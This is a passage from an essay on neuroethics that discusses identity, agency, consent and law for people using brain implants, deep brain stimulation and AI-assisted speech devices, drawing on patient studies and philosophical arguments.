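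Parfit himself wouldn't have thought this difference very important. He believed that what matters fades as the connections weaken, and they are equally weak after either upgrade. On his view, the size of an upgrade therefore matters more than its speed. Weir adds that people who value continuity for its own sake should prefer enhancements that change as little as possible, whereas transhumanists have larger changes in mind.

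Chalmers puts more weight on gradual change. He thinks a person could survive even a complete redesign of their mind if it happened one component at a time and each stage had reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. On the self-told view, a slow change also gives people time to make sense of it. But a device could do some of that interpretation for them. Turner and Schneider discuss lifelogs, in which cameras record someone's experiences and software edits the recordings into a story. Lifelogs could strengthen continuity by preserving memories, but weaken the person's role as the author of their own story.

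On the organism view, neither the speed nor the size of the change matters if the body stays alive. Some psychological theorists also care little about size, because they require only that basic capacities, such as the capacity for consciousness, continue.

Being able to reverse an enhancement does little to protect numerical identity. A person who survived the enhancement wouldn't need the reversal to remain the same person. If the person didn't survive, then on Weber's account restoring the old brain would only create a replica, as with the statue. A backup could bring the person back only on the wide psychological view.

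Being able to reverse an enhancement is more useful for finding out whether it was worth making. DeGrazia mentions patients who took the antidepressant Prozac for several months and then stopped. Some said they had felt fully like themselves only while taking it. They could compare the two states because they had lived in both, but someone choosing an unfamiliar enhancement can't make that comparison in advance.

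A trial of a radically more powerful mind would be harder to judge. Enhanced people might refuse to return to their original minds for reasons they couldn't have understood before. If they did return, they might no longer understand what they had given up.

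## Who is deciding when a device does part of the thinking?

Someone can remain the same person after an enhancement and still have less control over their own life. Agency means acting on one's own reasons and being the author of one's actions. When a device supplies some of those reasons, or carries out part of an action, it is harder to tell how much of the result is the person's own doing.

Nobody has an implant that reasons for them yet. But at least 200,000 people have some kind of neural implant, according to the New Yorker's *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (2021), and researchers have asked some of them how the implant affects their sense of control.

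### Two patients with the same implant

Around 2010, fifteen Australians with severe epilepsy received an experimental implant made by NeuroVista, a company in Seattle. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, and software fitted to each patient's seizures estimated the risk of another. If the risk was high, a handheld unit beeped and showed a red light, and the patient decided what to do.

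Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the patients. Four felt more confident, mostly because they could now do things that the threat of a seizure had ruled out. One ignored the warnings and "kept on doing my own thing". The sixth felt that she had lost control and became depressed.

Rita Leggett, whom the New Yorker later profiled, was the most enthusiastic patient. Before the trial she had a seizure every week or so and never knew when one was coming. The device warned her about fifteen minutes ahead, which gave her medicine time to work, and her seizures stopped. She told Gilbert that the device "became me".

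The unhappiest patient seems to have been Hannah Galvin, a dancer who had always treated her seizures as brief interruptions and didn't think of herself as epileptic. Her device's warning light flashed constantly because she was having as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. She felt as if somebody else was inside her head, and was relieved when surgeons took the device out.

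Both women got accurate information about their own brains, so accuracy can't explain why Leggett felt in control. She could do something useful with a warning, while Galvin got far more warnings than anyone could act on, and each one contradicted how she saw herself. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that doctors might reasonably decline to implant such a device in people who already struggle to fit their illness into their self-image.

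Leggett lost her implant in 2013, when NeuroVista ran out of money. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) reports interviews with one trial participant over six years. With the device, the patient felt more capable of acting, and suffered lasting trauma after its removal. *The Psychological Impacts of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces on Human Agency and Autonomy* (Gilbert, 2025) describes a similar attachment in a quadriplegic patient. Gilbert argues that the user and the AI system together gained a kind of agency neither could achieve alone, but warns of over-reliance, and of distress when the device is suddenly disconnected.

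These are a handful of volunteers describing their own feelings, and people can feel in control when they aren't. Leggett also said that nothing could stop her, which Gilbert and colleagues suggest may have been a distorted view of her abilities. The device worked unusually well for her. The New Yorker reports that it worked remarkably well for only three of the ten patients who completed the trial.

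### Do implants change what people are like?

Unlike NeuroVista's device, which only read brain activity, deep brain stimulation (DBS) alters it by sending electrical pulses through implanted electrodes. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease. In 2006 a French team reported that two years after otherwise successful operations, 65% of patients had gone through a breakdown in a marriage or relationship and 64% wanted to leave their careers. One man said he felt like RoboCop, under remote control.

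Reports like this led to a large literature on how DBS threatens personality and agency. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, reviewed more than 1,535 articles and found that few were first-hand studies of patients and that the theorising went far beyond the evidence. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, replied that the concerns were exaggerated but shouldn't be dismissed. The 2025 review *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* shows that the imbalance remains. Of the 77 texts it covered, 65 were opinion pieces or literature reviews, ten were interview studies and only two had quantitative data.

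*A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2024) reports the kind of study the critics had wanted. Before surgery, each patient named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing, such as humour or kindness. The patient and a partner or carer rated how strongly the patient showed each one before the operation and six and twelve months after it. Of the 49 patients who finished the study, four had a meaningful loss in at least one characteristic by six months and 23 had a meaningful gain. The partners' and carers' ratings gave almost the same result. Noise alone should have produced about as many losses as gains.

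A smaller survey, *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (2025), points the other way. Of its 17 DBS patients, 12 said they had become less extraverted and 11 said less conscientious. But they were recalling what they had been like before treatment, typically four years earlier, and *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* stresses that Parkinson's can change mood and personality by itself. The survey also included 15 patients who had no electrodes in their brains and got their medicine from a pump. Ten of them said they had become less conscientious, nearly the same proportion as in the DBS group. This suggests that much of the change came from the disease, or from how people remember their past, and not from the stimulation.

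Merner and colleagues had no comparison group either, and they asked only about traits people were afraid of losing, so they would have missed unwelcome new ones such as impulsiveness. Some patients and relatives in *Parkinson’s Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* (2021) reported new impulsiveness or irritability, which didn't always fade after a few months. So DBS probably leaves most patients with the traits they value in themselves, but it seems to change a minority in ways they didn't choose.

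A patient may also experience a change in character as recovery. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* describes Gilbert's distinction between deteriorative estrangement, where patients feel powerless and diminished, and restorative estrangement, where they feel they have regained the self they had before their illness. In his interviews with 17 DBS patients, those who had felt most alienated by their illness before treatment felt most estranged from themselves after it.

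### Software that finishes the sentence

Most implants that let paralysed people speak or move rely on shared control, in which the user starts an action and software completes or corrects it. The essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026) explains how this works for speech. As the patient tries to talk, electrodes record activity in the brain areas that control the mouth and throat. A neural network converts this activity into probabilities for each speech sound, and a language model then works out which sentence the patient was most likely trying to say. One such system produced 62 words a minute, with about 24% of the words wrong.

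The essay compares reading from these areas to mending a broken wire between intention and action. The comparison fits the electrodes better than the language model, which adds information of its own. Suppose a man tries to say "Call my brother". His brain signals fit "brother" three times as well as "mother", but he has asked for his mother 20 times as often, and the language model has learned this. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of 20 to 3 in favour of "mother", a probability of 87%, so the system calls the wrong person.

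Over a day of use, the language model prevents many more errors than it causes. But the errors it causes pull the man towards what he usually says, so he has to work hardest to be understood when he wants to say something unusual. He can correct these errors if the words appear on a screen first, but if a synthetic voice speaks the words as he goes, other people hear the mistake when he does.

Some devices act without being prompted by the user. An adaptive brain stimulator monitors the activity that comes before a tremor and adjusts its pulses within hundredths of a second. No patient could approve each adjustment, and few would want to. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* warns that a controller that keeps learning could gradually drift from the behaviour doctors tested, without the patient or the doctor noticing. It suggests setting safe limits in advance and having a clinician review any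 attempt to exceed them.

Users often feel that an action they produce together with a device is entirely their own. *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) cites interviews that Kögel and colleagues held with nine users of brain-computer interfaces. One woman said that by about her second day of training with a robotic arm, she had stopped thinking of it as a machine and started saying "I moved my arm". When the system made mistakes, users tended to blame themselves for not concentrating. Another participant described having to suppress all emotion to keep the system working, so the user was adapting to the machine as well as the machine to the user.

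Experiments show that this feeling of authorship can be wrong. In 1999 the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley had pairs of people move a computer cursor together over pictures of objects. One member of each pair secretly worked for the researchers and sometimes forced the cursor to stop at a particular object. The other person felt more strongly that they had meant to stop there if they heard the object's name a few seconds before the stop rather than half a minute before or just after it. Zhao and Lin cite work by Vlek and colleagues suggesting that brain-computer interfaces can produce a similar illusion of control. Software that shows a suggestion just before the user acts might do so too, because the thought would come at the right time to feel like the cause of the action.

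### Otto's notebook

Perhaps the software's contribution does belong to the user, because the software has become part of the user's mind. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the best-known argument for this in 1998. They imagined two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook, so he looks up the address in it and goes too.

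We would normally say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the same is true of Otto, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. They see no good reason to discount a process outside the head if it would count as thinking inside the head.

Clark and Chalmers didn't want every library book to count as part of its reader's mind, so they listed four features of Otto's case. The table shows how those features apply to Leggett's implant and to an AI assistant on a phone.

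| Condition | Otto's notebook | Leggett's implant | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person has it constantly and relies on it | Yes | Yes, until 2013 | Yes, for heavy users |
| It is easy to consult | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the service works |
| The person accepts what it provides automatically | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| The person knowingly accepted the content in the past | Yes, he wrote it | No, each warning was new | Mostly no |

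According to Zhao and Lin, the philosophers Guido Cassinadri and Marcello Ienca argue that Leggett's implant was part of her mind. They point to its permanent connection, the way she combined its information with her own, her trust in it and her dependence on it. These resemble the first three conditions. The fourth is harder to meet for any device that produces new information, though Clark and Chalmers weren't sure it was necessary.

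Critics such as Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that depending on something, however closely, doesn't make it part of you. A driver may be lost without a satnav, but that only shows that the satnav affects her thinking.

The fourth condition matters more once someone other than the user owns the device. If somebody changed a few addresses in Otto's notebook while he was asleep, he would trust the new entries in the morning as completely as the old ones. We would call this tampering, and it would work so well because he meets the third condition. An AI company that updates its assistant overnight may have better motives, but the user is in much the same position and may not know what has changed.

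The supplier of a device that does part of someone's thinking can keep changing it for as long as the person uses it, and can change it for all users at once. Parents and teachers also shape a child's mind a great deal before the child can object, but a teacher can't go back thirty years later and change the arithmetic they taught a six-year-old.

A device can be part of a person's mind without the person being in charge of it. A seizure happens inside the brain, but we don't think of it as something the patient does. Clark and Chalmers's argument is about where thinking happens, so it doesn't settle who is deciding.

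### A final say that is never worth using

Leggett's implant was much better than she was at detecting a seizure before it began. Whenever the warning light came on, she took her medicine. She was free to ignore it, but that would only have put her in danger.

Suppose a device has the same advantage in nearly everything, including money, health, work and friendships. Overruling it would almost always lead to a worse result, as centaur chess players found when their engines became much stronger than they were. A user who wants good results would gradually stop overruling it, and although they would keep the final say, having it would no longer change how their life went.

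Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, tries to put a limit on how much an augmented person can really consent to. Let B be the brain's processing capacity and F the flow of information between brain and machine. The capacity for consent depends on both:

capacity for consent = g(B, F), where F ≤ B

The function g rises with B and F. But the flow F can't exceed B, the amount the brain can handle, so the capacity for consent can never be greater than g(B, B), however powerful the machine becomes. If a user can properly consider 20 decisions a day and the device makes 1,000, they consider 2% of them. That share falls to 0.2% if the device gets ten times faster.

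The conclusion depends on Kitamura's assumption that any processing that makes consent valid must happen in the user's brain. Someone who agrees with Clark and Chalmers would reject this, because they think the machine's share of the work could also be the user's. Kitamura's solution is to raise B by adding laboratory-grown brain tissue along with the machine. This is speculative, and Kitamura accepts that adding a lot of tissue could threaten the person's identity.

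A final say can be worth having even if nobody uses it, just as a fire exit can stay shut for ten years and still protect everyone in the building, provided the door opens. For the user of a very capable device to have a working final say, they must be able to notice if it stops serving them, and then be able to do without it. Leggett would soon have noticed a failure, because she would have started having seizures without warning. Someone whose device had managed their career for twenty years might never find out about a better job it hadn't shown them, so their final say may not protect them.

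The most natural argument that the user is still the one deciding is that they choose the goals. A taxi passenger doesn't steer and may not know the route, but the journey is hers because she chose the destination, and she will notice if she ends up somewhere else. Similarly, a person could tell the device what they want out of life and let it work out how to achieve it.

This works well as long as the goals are clear and the device doesn't affect them. Many decisions are about the goals themselves, such as whether to accept a harsher treatment for the chance of a longer life, and people often discover what they want only while working through the options. If the device works through the options for them, they may never form a view of their own. An implant could also change what they want directly. The New Yorker describes a DBS patient who felt fifteen years younger and ruptured a disc trying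 to lift a pool table. She wanted to lift it, but she probably wouldn't have wanted to without the stimulation. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* notes that adaptive stimulators for depression already act on circuits involved in mood, and says there is no practical obstacle to using them to nudge people.

A different defence allows the device to propose both ends and means, as long as the person endorses the proposal on reflection. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that free will depends on whether people act on the desires they want to act on. An addict who takes a drug while wishing he didn't crave it is acting on a desire he rejects. By extension, a patient who listens to a surgeon's reasons, thinks them over and agrees to an operation has made that decision her own, even though she could never have come up with the plan. The same could be true of someone who thinks over a machine's advice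 and accepts it.

But this defence conflicts with the idea that the device is part of the mind. Clark and Chalmers's third condition is that the person automatically accepts what the device provides, while reflective endorsement requires them to stop and think about it. The more smoothly a device fits into someone's thinking, the fewer chances they have to endorse what it does. A persuasive device might also cause the person to endorse what it does, in which case their agreement proves little.

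People could partly avoid this problem by reviewing types of decision, since nobody can review 1,000 decisions a day. Most people could check once a month which types they leave to the device and whether they are happy with the results. They could also keep some decisions for themselves and accept slightly worse results. The claim that overruling the device always leaves people worse off assumes that only the result matters. Someone who picks her own holiday may enjoy it a little less than the one the device would have picked, and still prefer to have chosen it. Accepting a worse result is much harder to justify when the choice is between two cancer treatments.

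Some philosophers think this worry treats agency as too solitary. *Understanding the Ethical Issues of Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)* (2024) cites a proposal by Sara Goering and colleagues to treat agency as something people exercise with the help of others. A severely disabled person may depend on a carer to act at all, and a good carer makes them more independent. A device could do this too. But a carer usually understands roughly as much about the person's life as the person does, so it is easier to tell when a carer has taken over than when a device has.

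A device's effect on autonomy also depends on what the user could do before. *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* (2018) quotes an argument by Ienca and Pim Haselager that even a paralysed person whose implant has been hacked may have more autonomy overall than one with no implant. A healthy person who already makes their own decisions has much more autonomy to lose.

### The freedom to refuse

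All of this assumes that people choose their devices freely. Kitamura's model has them adopt only as much augmentation as they need to stay competitive with AI, which is a choice, but not a very free one. Competition between people can have the same effect. Suppose ten equally good applicants want a job that is worth £50,000 more to each of them than the alternative. An implant would improve their chances, but the cost and risk of surgery are as bad for each applicant as losing £2,000. With made-up but reasonable chances of success, one applicant's position looks like this:

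| Who gets the implant | Applicant's chance of the job | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | £5,000 |
| Only this applicant | 30% | £13,000 |
| Everyone | 10% | £3,000 |
| Everyone except this applicant | 2% | £1,000 |

The applicant is better off with the implant whatever the others do. But if all ten therefore get one, each ends up £2,000 worse off than if none had, and the same number of people get the job.

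The example leaves out any benefit to the employer or to customers. If the implant made surgeons safer, patients would gain even if the surgeons' careers didn't, and discouraging its use might be wrong. No current implant does anything like this for healthy people, so for now the pressure comes through ordinary software, as at the company whose engineers had a year to double their output with AI tools. An engineer there could dislike the tools and still have little choice about using them.

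*Superintelligence, Superintimate* warns that companies could collect brain recordings for medical reasons and later mine them for commercial ones, and that employers and insurers could eventually make sharing them a normal requirement.

Once someone has an implant, they also depend on its supplier. NeuroVista had spent $70 million by the time it ran out of investors. Leggett and her husband offered to remortgage their house to keep the device, according to the *MIT Technology Review* report quoted in jmason.ie's *A brain implant changed her life* (2024). But money alone couldn't solve the problem, because no company would have been left to help her if the battery ran out, a lead broke or the site became infected.

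Leggett had joined a trial of an experimental device, and trial participants commonly agree in advance to have it removed at the end. Zhao and Lin question how much that agreement should count later. Participants can't know beforehand what it is like to live with such a device for three years, and by then they may experience it as part of themselves. Zhao and Lin don't think this makes the original consent invalid, but they argue that researchers should ask again before they operate and should let people leave a study without giving up the implant. If the participant is still competent to decide, the later answer should normally override the earlier one, as it does when a patient changes their mind about a treatment they had agreed to in writing.

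That argument is persuasive about surgery, since few people would defend operating on a competent adult who says no. It doesn't settle who pays for years of batteries, repairs and software. A right to keep a device is of little use if no one maintains it, but if every small company had to guarantee maintenance for life, fewer might run trials.

### What the law protects

In 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain activity, and the information derived from it, in its constitution. Its Supreme Court applied the protection in 2023 in a case against Emotiv, an American company that sells headsets for recording brain activity through the scalp. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, had bought a headset and objected to the company storing his data. The court ordered Emotiv to delete it. The case concerned privacy and a removable headset, so we can learn little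 from it about devices that influence decisions.

Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four broader "neurorights". Cognitive liberty covers free decisions about one's own brain, and mental privacy covers access to brain data. Mental integrity protects people from having their mental states altered without consent, and psychological continuity protects their sense of being the same self over time. Cassinadri and Ienca think removing an implant against the patient's will violates the last two. The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz argues that existing rights to privacy, bodily integrity and freedom of thought already cover the main threats, so new rights aren't needed.

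Bublitz raises a more practical difficulty in a talk listed by the International Neuroethics Society (2024). An implant could fall under the law on bodies, minds, physical objects or software, each with different rules. Removing it without consent looks like an assault if it is part of the patient's body, but if it is equipment on loan, the company that lent it may have a claim to get it back. The software could belong to the company even if the electrodes belong to the patient.

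UNESCO adopted the first international recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. Zhao and Lin say it sets out principles to protect mental integrity and cognitive liberty. Like other UNESCO recommendations, it isn't binding, so its effect depends on what governments do with it.

China has moved fastest from trials to ordinary treatment. In March 2026 it approved NEO, an implant that helps people with paralysed hands, which Zhao and Lin call the first invasive brain-computer interface approved anywhere for clinical use. China's ethical guidelines for this kind of research, issued in 2024 and 2025, and its January 2026 rules for reviewing clinical studies cover consent before the operation, privacy and the right to withdraw. According to Zhao and Lin, none of them deals with a patient who agreed to removal and later changes their mind. Hubei Province has set a price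 of 3,139 yuan for removing an implant. Zhao and Lin worry that without a similar arrangement for patients who want to keep theirs, hospitals will treat removal as the default.

These measures mainly protect people from others who would read, alter or remove something without permission. They do less for someone who is free to refuse an implant but loses out to a colleague who has one. A government could ban employers from requiring implants or asking for brain data, but stopping them from promoting whoever gets the most done would be much harder.
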